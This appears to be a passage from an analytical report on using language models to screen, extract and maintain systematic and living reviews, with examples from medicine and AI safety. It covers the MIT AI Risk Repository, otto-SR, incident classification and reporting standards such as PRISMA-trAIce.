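Most researchers who test extraction recommend that a person check every value. Schroeder and colleagues built a free program, AIDE, that requires this check. It shows the model's answer beside the paper, can jump to the page the answer came from, and records each value only after the user approves it. Some users asked for a button to record all the values at once, but the developers refused. The developers believe AIDE saves time but say their evidence is anecdotal.

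Requiring a person to approve each extracted value doesn't guarantee that they check it carefully. After approving 50 correct values in a row, they may approve the next one without reading the source. As in labelling, seeing the model's answer first also makes people more likely to agree with it.

A 2025 medical study cited by Cinar and colleagues gives some idea of the results. In it, Gartlehner and colleagues compared two ways of extracting data from 63 studies. When people worked with drafts from Claude, 91% of the data were accurate, compared with 89% when people worked without a model. The assisted method did at least as well, but about one value in 11 was still wrong after a person had worked with the draft.

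Those figures alone don't show how good people are at catching a model's mistakes, because that depends on how many mistakes the drafts contained. If a share *e* of the draft values is wrong, checkers catch a share *c* of the errors, and they don't spoil any correct values, then

final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*)

A final error rate of 9% could mean that 20% of the draft values were wrong and the checkers caught 55% of the errors, or that 10% were wrong and the checkers caught only 10% of the errors. A team that reports only its final accuracy can't tell whether the checkers caught many errors or the draft had few to begin with.

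Checking also works better for some errors than for others. A person who compares a value with a genuine quote will probably notice an invented judge or sample size. They won't find a missing row by approving the values in a draft, and a misread table can look correct if the quote comes from damaged text. People therefore need to see the original table, with its headings, and count its rows against those in the form.

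Independent extraction is safer for the few fields that determine a review's conclusion, such as attack success rates. One person records the values before seeing the model's draft, and the team then compares the two, much as Cochrane requires for outcome data. For descriptive fields, where mistakes matter less, the team can use the model's draft after a person has checked it.

A team can measure how well its checkers work by planting errors in the draft. Suppose it changes 40 correct values without telling the checkers, who catch 30 of the changes and also find 90 real errors. Their catch rate is about 75%, which suggests that the draft contained about 120 real errors and that 30 remain. With only 40 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 59% to 87%, so the number remaining could be as low as 13 or as high as 63. The estimate also assumes that planted errors are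 as hard to spot as real ones. The team should therefore imitate the mistakes that language models make when extracting data, by swapping two models' results, moving a number to the next column and deleting some rows. Afterwards, it has to correct any planted errors that the checkers missed.

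## Keeping a review up to date

A review covers the literature up to the date of its last search. To keep it current, the team has to repeat most of the work of screening and data extraction for papers that have appeared since. It also has to revisit some older decisions, because a new term, category or model can make them inconsistent with later ones.

### The update cycle

To update a review, the team reruns the original search, limited to records added to the database since the last run. Filtering by publication date instead can miss papers that were indexed months after they came out. The team can also let the new search period overlap the previous one by a few weeks and remove the duplicates.

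The team then screens only the new records. Some will be later versions of papers it already has, such as the conference version of a preprint. For these, it should check whether the results have changed instead of adding a second study. Software doesn't help much with this step. *Using automation to streamline living systematic reviews*, from the British medical research centre NIHR Bristol BRC, summarises a 2023 review of 11 tools, which found that the tools needed to get better at linking related studies. None of the 11 both covered the whole process and had a complete, published validation. The researchers had practical experience of the problem because they had monitored new evidence on COVID-19 and suicidal behaviour every day for two years.

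After extracting the new data, the team decides whether its conclusions still hold. If it pools results and tests them at the usual 5% level after every update, it will eventually find effects that aren't there. If there is no real effect and each update adds the same amount of data, ten tests give about a 19% chance of at least one false positive. Trial sequential analysis, a method from medicine, deals with this by requiring stronger evidence in the early tests. Most AI safety reviews compare findings in prose, so they need a simpler safeguard, such as listing the studies behind each conclusion and rereading the conclusion whenever a new study is relevant to it.

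The team then publishes a numbered version with the date of the last search, the papers added or removed, and the model and prompt it used. Older versions should stay available so that readers can look up the version somebody cited. When the team stops updating the review, it should say so publicly and give the date of the final search.

### What tools have automated

*The Phases of Living Evidence Synthesis Using AI* (2026), published in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, looked for software that teams had used or built for living reviews. It found 24 studies and 34 tools, some of which served several phases.

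| Phase | Tools |
|---|---|
| Searching and deciding eligibility | 18 |
| Extracting data and assessing bias | 20 |
| Synthesis and analysis | 10 |
| Publishing the update | 1 |

RobotReviewer LIVE was the only tool for publishing updates and the only one that covered all four phases. The other figures exaggerate how much the software does without people. Of the 34 tools, 22 are semi-automated, meaning a person reviews or decides something at critical points, and the list includes EndNote, a reference manager. The only large language models listed are GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, both used for extraction. The search ended in April 2025, so it missed later systems, and it may also have missed tools whose developers didn't use the phrase "living evidence".

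Recall averaged 96% across the nine studies that reported it. That average is hard to use because it mixes screening with extraction and uses the midpoint wherever a study gave a range. It also doesn't show whether recall held up from one update to the next. Precision ranged from 0.2% to 100%. Only three of the 24 studies measured efficiency, all for searching and screening, and one of them reported a 46% reduction in time per abstract.

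*AI-assisted Living Evidence Databases for Conservation Science* (2025), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, describes a more complete system. The software collects papers from publishers, screens them in several steps and extracts data into a fixed form. People and models together turn a complex protocol into inclusion rules, and a statistical stopping rule limits the screening. The system found 97% of the studies in an earlier large manual review when it ran without human help.

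The system also found many relevant studies that the manual review had left out, so the 97% figure is its recall on only the studies people had found. The test used existing literature, and it shows that the software can rebuild a review. That is encouraging, but an AI safety team would still need to know how well the software performs after two more years of new vocabulary.

### The history of the AI Risk Repository

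The AI Risk Repository, the best-documented living resource in AI safety, relies on people for almost everything. Slattery and colleagues began it as a conventional systematic review, with a protocol registered in April 2024. On 4 April they searched Scopus, a large index of academic papers, and seven preprint servers. A record had to mention AI, a structured overview ("framework", "taxonomy" or "review") and a danger ("risk", "harm" or "hazard").

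Two people screened the records independently using ASReview, the active-learning tool. Each labelled a random 1% of the search results, and the program ranked the rest with a simple classifier based on word frequencies. The screeners planned to stop when they had met four conditions:

- they had found all four papers they already knew to be important;
- they had screened at least twice the estimated number of relevant records;
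- they had screened more than 10% of the collection;
- the last 50 records were all irrelevant.

Slattery and colleagues had met the last three stopping conditions while one of the four known papers was still several thousand places down the ranking. They attribute this to a bug in the model. After they switched to a neural network that compares meanings, the missing paper appeared within the first two records. If they hadn't been checking for that paper, a run of 50 irrelevant records would have looked like a good reason to stop.

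The searches and expert suggestions produced 17,288 different records. The team screened 7,945 and left the other 9,343 unread under the stopping rule. It read 91 documents in full and included 43 in the first version of the review. Of these, 21 came from the database search, 13 from citation searching and nine from experts.

The MIT AI Risk Repository gives these figures for its four releases:

| Version | Released | Frameworks added | Risk categories added (approximate) |
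|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | 770 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 13 | 300 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 9 | 600 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 9 | 200 |

The running totals are not quite consistent. The law firm Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository* gives 1,612 risks after version 3. Adding 200 would make about 1,810, but the published total after version 4 is 1,725. The team may have merged or removed entries, or the figures may count different things. The version 4 announcement also describes the database as covering 65 frameworks, which was the total before that release. A change log that listed removals as well as additions would let readers reconcile the numbers.

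All the frameworks added since version 1 came from suggestions. Twice a year, the team screens documents submitted through a public form or suggested by experts, including people who wrote existing frameworks. The team doesn't rerun the April 2024 search as part of this process.

| Period | Documents recommended | Included | Share included |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to March 2025 | 44 | 22 | 50% |
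| March to December 2025 | 78 | 9 | 12% |

The fall from 50% to 12% could mean that few eligible frameworks were left to find, or that people sent in less suitable documents. We can't tell which from the suggestions alone, because nobody knows how many frameworks appeared in the same period. Rerunning the search and screening the new results would give a separate estimate.

The publication dates show that suggestions partly make up for what the first search missed. Of the 13 frameworks in version 2, six date from 2018 to 2023, before the search. Version 4 added one from 2023, four from 2024 and four from 2025. Some of the older documents may have been in the 9,343 unread records, and others may never have come up in the search, so a reader can't assume that version 4 covers everything published before December 2025.

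Automation played a small part. ASReview set the order in which people read the original titles and abstracts, but people made every decision. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024), at least one reviewer screens each suggested update, and a single author extracts the risks and assigns their categories. The team publishes every inclusion and exclusion. Slattery and colleagues used Claude for feedback on their paper's writing, but they mention no language model in their methods for searching, screening, extraction or coding. They acknowledge that having two people extract and code independently would reduce errors.

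The team has fallen behind schedule even with this small workload. In December 2024 it planned to publish an update every quarter of 2025, but it released only two that year. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's guide to its resources, which mentions work from April 2026, still lists the December 2025 release as the latest. If nothing has been released since, the team is already behind even a half-yearly schedule.

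A model could help most by screening the results of a search repeated every six months, which the team does not currently do. People could then read the papers it kept and a sample of those it dropped. The team would still receive suggestions, and comparing these with the search results would show what each source misses.

### How an old review goes wrong

An unchanged query becomes less complete as researchers adopt new words. For example, the Repository's query would miss a hypothetical paper called "A catalogue of failures in language agents" if its abstract never used "AI" or one of the three words for danger. To detect this problem, a team can test its current query on every paper that arrived through citations or suggestions and record the share it finds. If that share falls from one update to the next, the query needs new terms. The team then has to search for those terms over the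 whole period of the review, since some researchers will have used them before the team noticed.

A review's categories also become outdated. In April 2025 the Repository added a category for multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact. Slattery and colleagues report that only 7% of frameworks cover these risks. Before then, coders had to put such risks in other categories, so the 7% figure is too low unless the team rechecked the older entries.

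Early mistakes can last for the life of the review, because each update screens only new records. A relevant paper that the model excluded in the first round won't come up again unless somebody suggests it or a later paper cites it. Switching to a better model doesn't fix this unless the old records are screened again.

Changing the model can also create a false trend. A supplier may withdraw the model a team has been using, or put a new version behind the same name. The classifier in the earlier example, with 95% recall and 90% specificity, labels 11.7% of papers as AI safety research when the true share is 2%. If its replacement has the same recall but 95% specificity, that figure falls to 6.8%. A chart joining the two series would show AI safety's share of papers falling by more than 40%, even though only the classifier had changed.

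A team can delay this by requesting a dated version of a model instead of whichever is newest. It can also run a model on its own computers, as the conservation project does, so that no supplier can withdraw it. Eventually the team will want a better model anyway.

### Checking a new model against the old one

To find out how a new model changes the results, the team runs the old and new models with the same prompt on a fixed set of papers that people have labelled. The table shows an invented result for 100 relevant papers.

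| | New model keeps | New model drops |
|---|---|---|
| Old model keeps | 80 | 12 |
| Old model drops | 2 | 6 |

Recall has fallen from 92% to 82%. The models disagreed on 14 of the 100 papers, and only those 14 help show which model is better. The old model found 12 of them and the new model found the other 2. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1.3% of the time, so the team can be fairly confident that the new model misses more relevant papers. The team should loosen the prompt or the cut-off, test the result on different labelled papers, and put off the switch if recall is still too low.

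The set needs irrelevant papers too, since a new model could raise recall simply by keeping more papers, relevant or not. The team should also run the old model twice, because answers vary between runs. If those two runs disagree on 14 papers, a similar number of disagreements between the old and new models is weak evidence of a real difference, unless most of the changes are in the same direction, such as from exclude to include. Running the model on the set before every update of the review would reveal changes the supplier hasn't announced.

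A model may do equally well every year on a fixed set of labelled papers from 2024 while missing more and more of the new ones, so each update also needs some newly labelled papers. If recall holds steady on the old set but falls on the new one, the vocabulary or the subject has probably changed, and the team should revise its prompt. The team should also keep some labels private, because a later model could learn published ones during training.

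How many old records the team has to process again depends on what changed:

| Change | What to process again |
|---|---|
| New search term | Results for that term over the whole period |
| Looser inclusion rule | Records excluded under the old rule |
| Stricter inclusion rule | Papers already in the review |
| New category | Papers in neighbouring categories and in "other" |
| New model, and the review reports trends | Every record, with the new model |
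| New model, and the review only lists papers | A sample of old exclusions, then all of them if the sample contains relevant papers |

Changing a review's inclusion criteria is much easier if the team has stored the reason for each exclusion. If the team decides to include forum posts, for example, it can rescreen only the records it excluded for being forum posts.

If trends matter and the team can't reprocess every paper, it can run both the old and new models on one recent batch while the old model is still available. The difference between their results gives a correction for joining the two series, but only a rough one, because the difference may not be the same for papers from other years.

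### AI safety datasets that models maintain

As of 2026, the closest examples in AI safety of using language models to keep a review up to date are datasets in which a model sorts incidents and policy documents. Other people have already collected the material, so these projects don't have to search for or screen research papers.

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) introduced a tool that uses a language model to classify reports of harm from AI in the public AI Incident Database. The tool assigns each incident to the Repository's risk categories and rates the severity of the harm. It became the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which uses the model's labels without a person reviewing each one.

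The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of whether to replace the tracker's model, Claude Sonnet 4. Two people independently classified ten incidents in five ways, including type of risk, cause, and risk level under the EU's AI Act, and then agreed on final answers. Sonnet 4 and seven other models classified the same incidents.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 did best overall, but every model had trouble with the EU risk levels. Four of the eight models agreed with the final human answers less than expected by chance, on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. The researchers had Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations and propose five clarifications to the prompt. With all of them added, Opus 4.6 agreed with the human answers at least as well as the two people agreed with each other on all five classifications. It was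 also the most consistent model, giving the same answer in 94% of repeated ratings on average, compared with 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

A model could reach that human benchmark while doing worse than the average reviewer. The benchmark measures agreement between the two reviewers, but the researchers compared the models with the final answers, which the reviewers had helped to write. As in the extraction test by Cinar and colleagues, each reviewer probably matched the final answers more often than the two matched each other.

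Ten incidents is also a very small sample, as the researchers point out, because each one moves a score by ten percentage points. And they tested the revised prompt on the same incidents that had led them to revise it. They plan to label more incidents, hold some back for checking later updates, and reclassify the entire database with the new model and prompt. Reclassifying everything would keep the switch from creating a false trend, but it may change figures that people have already cited from the tracker.

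The MIT AI Risk Initiative also uses a language model to sort laws and policy documents. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a pilot in which researchers compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents and then mapped more than 950 documents. The initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* now covers over 1,000, using a snapshot of the collection from 23 March 2026. Giving the date is good practice because the collection keeps growing. The team corrects mistakes found in spot-checks, but a systematic validation is still under way.

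An error can remain in a review after it has been discovered. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* notes that the model applied the category "governance failure" too poorly for readers to rely on the finding that it is among the most covered risks. Another page from the initiative ranks governance failure second by the number of documents that cover it. Anyone who copies that ranking without the note will repeat the error. It would be safer to remove the category from every ranking until the team has reclassified the documents.

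### When maintenance stops

*The Phases of Living Evidence Synthesis Using AI* is a living review, and its protocol lists four reasons to consider retiring it: the evidence has become conclusive, the question no longer matters for decisions, a year has passed without new eligible studies, or the money or staff have run out. In AI safety, running out of money or staff is probably the most likely reason, because new studies keep appearing and few questions are close to settled.

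Slattery and colleagues have promised to say clearly on the Repository's website if it becomes a static archive. The Longterm Wiki, a reference site with pages on AI safety and the organisations involved in it, has already posted a notice that nobody has actively maintained it since May 2026. Readers can still use its older material and know to look elsewhere for anything later.

A language model writes and edits Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. Lawfare reported that no article appeared to have changed for more than three months after 24 April 2026, and that the site had also stopped processing corrections suggested by people. A living review that runs automatically could fail in the same way. If the search breaks or the supplier withdraws the model, the review's website will look the same as before. A page that shows the date of the last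 successful search and the number of new records would make the failure visible.

Arb Research has expressed interest in updating the Shallow Review in real time. Parts of the existing process would suit this, since a program could collect new papers and forum posts every week and a model could propose which agenda each belongs to. The categories are harder to keep current, because the team redraws them for each edition and was unhappy with the automated versions it tried. The team could add links to the existing agendas during the year, mark each as unchecked until a person has read it, and leave the categories alone until the next annual edition.

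## Whether systematic methods can keep pace with safety research

A review team keeps pace with AI safety research if it can process a year's papers in less than a year. Language models have sped up reading abstracts much more than the rest of the work, so whether a team can keep up depends mainly on what it does with the papers after finding them.

### A labour budget for one year of papers

Silva and Oduro counted 20,160 papers at their ten conferences in 2025, up from 14,513 in 2024 and 6,946 in 2020. If two people each read every 2025 abstract at one minute per abstract, they would need 672 hours in total, or about 11 working weeks each at six hours a day.

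Suppose a model screens the abstracts first and keeps 12.1%, the share that Silva and Oduro's first stage kept for safety and ethics combined. Two people can check those 2,439 papers in about 81 hours, and both can read a random sample of 1,000 exclusions in another 33. The total is about 115 hours, a saving of 83%. At the prices Huotala and colleagues give, running the model would cost about $20 with Llama 4 Maverick or $770 with Claude Opus 4.7.

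A minute per abstract is optimistic. At the 89 seconds that Huotala and colleagues cite, the totals rise to 997 hours without the model and 170 with it. The 12.1% is also too low for 2025, because it averages six years in which safety research grew quickly. Silva and Oduro classed 12.4% of 2025 papers as safety and ethics after a later step had removed some, so their first stage must have kept more. If it kept 16%, checking those papers at a minute each would take 108 hours instead of 81. Even so, two people could finish the screening in a few weeks.

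The sample of 1,000 exclusions is large enough to be useful here. If none of them is relevant, at most about 0.3% of all 17,721 exclusions are, or 53 papers, few compared with the 1,282 safety papers Silva and Oduro found for 2025. If five are relevant, the best estimate is about 89 missed papers, and the team should revise the prompt and screen again.

Extraction takes much longer. The COVID-19 review that Cinar and colleagues used as their reference covered 536 papers, and people spent February to December 2024 extracting the data. At that pace, the 1,282 safety papers from 2025 would take about 26 months. A team of the same size would fall further behind every year, even if screening took no time.

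GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 each processed the same 536 papers for less than $10. But people still have to check the results, because GPT-5 matched the human answers only 82% of the time.

The next table gives estimated hours for a review of all 1,282 papers, assuming that each person takes 30 minutes per paper for extraction and 20 for quality appraisal. With a model, one person spends the 30 minutes extracting the main results independently and checking the model's draft of the other fields. Two people still appraise every paper. These times are guesses and exclude writing the protocol, settling disagreements and writing up the findings.

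| Task | Hours without a model | Hours with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Screening abstracts | 672 | 81 |
| Checking 1,000 exclusions | – | 33 |
| Extracting data | 1,282 | 641 |
| Appraising quality | 855 | 855 |
| Total | 2,809 | 1,610 |

The model reduces screening time by 83% but total review time by 43%. A perfect screener that needed no human checks would cut the remaining hours by only 7%. Extraction and appraisal now limit how fast a review can be done, and both need people who understand the experiments.

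A test of screening for a living medical review supports the same conclusion. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* reports that the model kept every study included in the final review and would cut the screening work for updates by about 80%, but that extraction is still difficult.

The time a review takes depends heavily on its scope. Under the budget's assumptions, a question with 50 relevant papers would need about 25 hours of extraction and 33 of appraisal with a model's help. Small reviews can be fast even without language models. Bond University's *What is a 2weekSR?* describes a review of whether drinking more fluids prevents repeated urinary tract infections, which four experienced people completed in 61 person-hours over nine working days. They used older automation tools and had set aside the time to work on nothing else. Getting the manuscript to its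 accepted version brought the total to 71 person-hours.

A team of that kind could probably keep a review of a narrow AI safety question up to date, such as whether output filters stop jailbreaks. Extracting comparable data from the whole field would take about 1,600 hours a year, roughly a full-time job for one person, not counting preprints and forum posts.

### otto-SR and the case for automation

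The most ambitious results come from otto-SR, a system that uses language models for most of a medical review. Cao, Arora and colleagues described it in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a preprint first posted in June 2025. The user uploads the search results, and Gemini 2.0 Flash converts the PDFs to structured text. GPT-4.1 then screens the abstracts and full papers, and o3-mini-high extracts the data.

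The study compared language-model screening and extraction with the work of graduate-level researchers. The screening test used 32,357 records from five reviews and treated the original reviewers' decisions after full-text reading as correct. The extraction test used 4,495 data points from 495 studies. People compared the original reviews' data with the new answers, without knowing the source of each, and decided which was right.

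| Measure | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|
| Screening recall | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Screening specificity | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Extraction accuracy | 93.1% | 79.7% |

The team then ran the system on the 12 reviews in one issue of Cochrane's database. The searches for those reviews had returned 146,276 results. The system wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review and found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. With the new data, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost its significant result.

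This is a strong argument for automation. Memorised answers might inflate a system's score when it reproduces a published review, but they can't easily explain how it found studies the review left out. If human reviewers miss that much evidence, requiring human screening could make a review less complete as well as slower. Fast updates would also let a team correct an outdated conclusion within weeks.

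However, the human scores make the comparison less convincing. Cao and colleagues describe their human baseline as a traditional two-person workflow, but it missed 18% of the relevant papers. Scherbakov and colleagues cite an estimate of 3% for a pair of reviewers. The graduate researchers may have known less about the topics than the original reviewers, whose decisions served as the answer key, and may have had less reason to be careful than people working on their own review.

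The test had about nine data points per study, so at 93.1% accuracy, only about half of the studies would have all nine correct if errors were independent. That accuracy may be good enough for a meta-analysis that uses two or three of the nine, but someone has to check those two or three.

Cao and colleagues originally said that the system had reproduced and updated the 12 reviews in two days, which they equated with 12 work-years. *Why can't Epidemiology be automated (yet)?* (2025) points out that this assumes one year of work per review. A review can take a year to appear without a year of full-time work, because much of the delay comes from waiting for co-authors, peer reviewers and editors. The urinary infection review took less than two weeks of one person's working hours. If the 12 Cochrane reviews had each taken 500 person-hours, the total would be nearer three or four work-years,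 and two days would still be extremely fast.

The two-day figure may also leave out some human work. According to a revised abstract, two people reviewed all the discrepancies and verified the screening and extraction results behind the meta-analyses. The revised abstract no longer gives a time or calls the system "superhuman", and it describes reproducing each review's primary analysis rather than the whole review. But Cao's May 2026 conference abstract repeats the two-day figure and "superhuman".

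Removing false inclusions could take people a lot of time in a search of this size. If specificity stayed at 97.9%, the system would have kept about 3,000 irrelevant records from the 146,276, compared with 114 eligible studies. The actual number may have been much lower, but any estimate of the labour saved should account for the time people spent removing irrelevant records.

Outsiders have had little chance to test these claims. UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a page for health librarians, said in July 2025 that its writer couldn't assess the system without access to it, though the developers had offered to share a trial version when it was ready. The page reports that the tool had still not been released to the public in 2026.

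*Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, 2026) raises a broader criticism of how researchers test such systems. It examined 229 studies that ran 440 tests of language models on review tasks. In 439 of the tests, the researchers did not report fixing the test set before they began improving their prompts. Without that safeguard, scores may be too high. The studies also reported little about their protocols or the models they used.

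Cao co-wrote that critique, so at least one of otto-SR's developers accepts that the field needs better safeguards. Lai and colleagues also found that researchers were usually cautious, claiming that a model was ready for practical use in about half of the tests, and nearly always with qualifications.

It is also unclear how often extra studies change a review's conclusions. A result can lose or gain statistical significance after a tiny change in the estimate, so three changes in 12 reviews don't necessarily mean three different recommendations for doctors. Hamilton and colleagues repeated the searches, full-text screening and data extraction of published reviews and often got inconsistent results, but these seldom changed the pooled estimates meaningfully. People who want automation because human reviews are unreliable and people who oppose it because models make mistakes both have to show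 that the errors matter.

Otto-SR's results are a poor guide to the labour an AI safety review would need. The 12 Cochrane reviews had 114 eligible studies in total, less than a tenth of the number of safety papers at the ten conferences in 2025. Most of the system's work was discarding irrelevant records, which already takes little labour with models. It had to extract data from relatively few studies, and those came from a field with established study designs.

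### What faster processing leaves undone

A fast system can collect every paper on a defence against jailbreaks, but to judge whether the defence works, the reviewer still has to decide which experiments are trustworthy and whether their results can be compared.

Medicine has standard tools for the first of these tasks, but evidence is mixed on whether models can use them. Cao and colleagues tested otto-SR's judgements on 345 studies using Gwet's AC2, a version of AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses. Agreement with the human reference was 0.98 for randomised trials, 0.95 for observational studies and 0.74 for studies of diagnostic tests. Like AC1, AC2 can be high even when there are mistakes on the less common ratings.

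*Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) reported a much worse result with ChatGPT-o3. The model identified only 47% of the trials that people had rated as having a low risk of bias, and it rated more trials as high-risk than people did. A review that gave less weight to high-risk trials would discount a lot of good evidence if it relied on these ratings. The paper concluded that o3 could assist reviewers but shouldn't be the only assessor. The studies used different models and measures, so the gap between their results could have several explanations.

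AI safety reviewers don't have a shared tool for appraising studies. For a jailbreak experiment, they might ask whether people had checked the automated judge, whether the researchers had tuned the attack on the requests they used for testing, and whether they had tried to break the defence with an attack designed for it. A language model could look for the answers in each paper. But people first have to agree on the questions and on how serious each failing is, and using a faster model won't produce that agreement.

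Differences between experiments can also make a quick synthesis misleading. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt. An experiment that allows one attempt per request will find a success rate of 5%, while one that allows 100 will find a rate of more than 99% (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). Both results can be correct for the same model. A program that averages them gets 52%, which doesn't describe either experiment.

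Medical researchers have reduced this problem for some conditions by agreeing on a core set of outcomes that every trial should report. AI safety researchers could do the same for common experiments, for example by always reporting success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Reviewers could then compare papers with much less interpretation, and extraction would be easier to automate. This would probably help reviews more than another improvement in screening, but it depends on the researchers who run the experiments, and reviewers can't impose it on existing papers.

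By the time a review appears, its findings may also concern models that few people still use. Gandhi and colleagues published their assessment of o3 in July 2026, more than a year after OpenAI released it and almost a year after GPT-5 came out. The COVID-19 review behind the extraction test covered papers up to December 2023 and appeared in 2026.

Automation can remove only part of this delay. If researchers take six months to publish an experiment and reviewers take another 12 to include it, readers learn about a model at least 18 months after the test. Cutting the reviewers' time to two months reduces the delay to eight. Eight months may still be too long for a question such as whether the newest chatbot will help someone plan a cyberattack, and running the test again would be more useful than reviewing old results.

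Other findings last longer. Evidence that automated judges overcount successful attacks could affect how people read future papers, even if those judges are obsolete. Reviewers also need old results to tell whether defences are improving from one model generation to the next. They should record when each experiment took place and which model version it used, and separate conclusions about a method from conclusions about a product.

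The objections therefore apply most strongly to a review that tries to give one current estimate of how safe AI systems are. They apply less to a living map of the evidence, which lists what researchers have tested, on which models and with what methods. Such a map can be useful even when the results can't be pooled, and it would show which models nobody has tested.

### Expert updates between full reports

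The *International AI Safety Report* has found another way to publish quickly, by issuing short updates between full reports. It assesses the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and around 100 experts contribute, with the backing of some 30 countries. The first full report came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Because the field changes a lot in a year, the team published two Key Updates in between, one in October 2025 on new capabilities and their implications for risk, and one in November on technical safeguards and risk management.

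The updates save time mainly by leaving out the slowest parts of a systematic review, which are screening every paper and filling in the same form for each one. The writers can go straight to the developments that seem important, including results in a company's system card, and explain how far to trust them. The labour budget shows that this kind of judgement is scarce.

However, readers have to rely on the experts' choice of evidence. They can't calculate what share of the relevant studies the experts considered, and another group might pick different ones. If an update doesn't mention a study, readers can't tell whether the experts rejected it, thought it unimportant or never saw it. Readers can find this out from a systematic review that publishes its exclusions, but such a review takes many more hours.

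A project can combine the two methods. A small team could maintain a database with a model's help, and experts could use it to write a short update two or three times a year. They would appraise only the studies that might change a conclusion. The experts' own references would also show which relevant studies the database had missed.

The experts would still select what to discuss, so the update would not be a systematic review, but readers could compare their selection with the full list. For policymakers who need an answer this quarter, this arrangement is probably a better use of limited staff than trying to extract everything.

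### What standards ask of authors

Organisations that publish systematic reviews now accept some use of AI, as long as people remain responsible for the result. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out the terms on behalf of Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (social policy), JBI (health care) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence.

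Under the statement, review authors are responsible for both the decision to use AI and the finished review. They should use AI with human oversight and report any use that makes or suggests a judgement. They therefore have to report using a model that recommends excluding a paper, even if a person makes the final decision. In its summary, Cochrane adds that authors must ensure AI does not compromise the rigour or integrity of their work.

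The four bodies also support RAISE, short for Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis. According to Flemyng and colleagues, its recommendations are tailored to roles including review authors, specialists in review methods and developers of AI tools. Developers, for example, should publish clear information to help authors decide whether a tool is suitable. This division makes sense because an author can test a tool on one review but usually can't find out how its developers built and tested it.

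Neither document binds AI safety researchers who publish elsewhere, and "human oversight" can range from reading every excluded abstract to skimming the final list. Authors need a more detailed checklist to show what they did.

Most use PRISMA 2020, a standard list of what to report in a systematic review. Holst, Moenck and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews*, proposed an addition called PRISMA-trAIce. The paper describes it as having 14 items, although its table lists 17. Authors should report:

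- each tool's name, version and developer, and the task it performed;
- the full prompts and main settings, and how they revised the prompts;
- how many people checked the output, how much of it they checked, and whether they worked independently;
- how they measured the tool's performance, and the results;
- how many records the tool excluded and how many people excluded.

The labour budget would show that a model screened 20,160 records and excluded 17,721, and that two people checked 1,000 of those exclusions. It would also include the number of relevant papers found in that sample. Without these numbers, a reader might assume that people had read all the abstracts.

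PRISMA-trAIce is not an official PRISMA checklist. In August 2026, Moher, Page and colleagues wrote on behalf of the group that oversees PRISMA, in a paper titled *PRISMA-trAIce*, that they did not endorse the checklist. They objected that its developers had not followed the group's process or adequately explained how they chose the items, and said the name could confuse authors. They agree that PRISMA needs guidance on AI, and say they and their collaborators will soon publish some.

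Holst and colleagues had already acknowledged that they held no formal consensus process, arguing that one could take years and produce guidance for outdated technology. They proposed instead to revise their checklist every year with help from other researchers. The disagreement resembles the one about reviews themselves, because a slower process can examine each item more carefully but may finish too late. Authors who need a checklist now can use the items in PRISMA-trAIce, provided they don't present it as an official standard.

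*PRISMA-LLM* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026), another unofficial proposal, followed in September 2026 and drew on 888 papers about automating reviews. Among papers published since 2023, 38% of those about software products reported no evaluation, compared with 9.3% of those about language models. Of 118 papers that were entirely positive about a language model, 52% still reported at least one problem that made it too unreliable for its intended job.

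Zabaleta and Lin treat a system's complexity separately from the harm its mistakes can do. They define five levels of technical complexity, from ready-made software to cooperating AI agents, but ask for stronger testing of any system that can change which evidence enters the review. The screener in the labour budget could be a single prompt, which would put it at the second level. It would still need careful testing, because it decides alone on more than 16,000 papers that nobody will read.

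### arXiv's limit on review papers

Automation also makes it easy to produce surveys that nobody has checked. In October 2025, arXiv announced that its computer science section would accept review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Workshop review generally isn't enough. arXiv said it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, that language models had made them quick to write, and that most were little more than annotated bibliographies. It said the change was to its practice, not its policy, because moderators had previously accepted such papers at their discretion.

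The concern is reasonable because a survey takes much less time to generate than to check. Comparing 200 citations with their sources, at five minutes each, takes almost 17 hours. Readers who skip this check may copy an invented result into their own work, and later language models may learn from both the survey and that work. A large supply of weak surveys also makes careful ones harder to find.

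Peer review only partly solves this problem. Reviewers can recognise a survey that has no argument, but they seldom rerun a search or recheck the extracted data, so a polished review with serious omissions could pass. The rule also applies to careful systematic reviews written entirely by people, which must wait months for a journal or conference to reach a decision.

For AI safety, that delay offsets some of the time automation saves. If a team finishes a review in two months and waits six for acceptance, its search is already half a year old when the paper reaches arXiv. The team could submit the first version for peer review to have its methods examined, then publish dated updates on its own website. Each update should include the data, the excluded records and the results of the latest checks, because no journal will have reviewed the new material.
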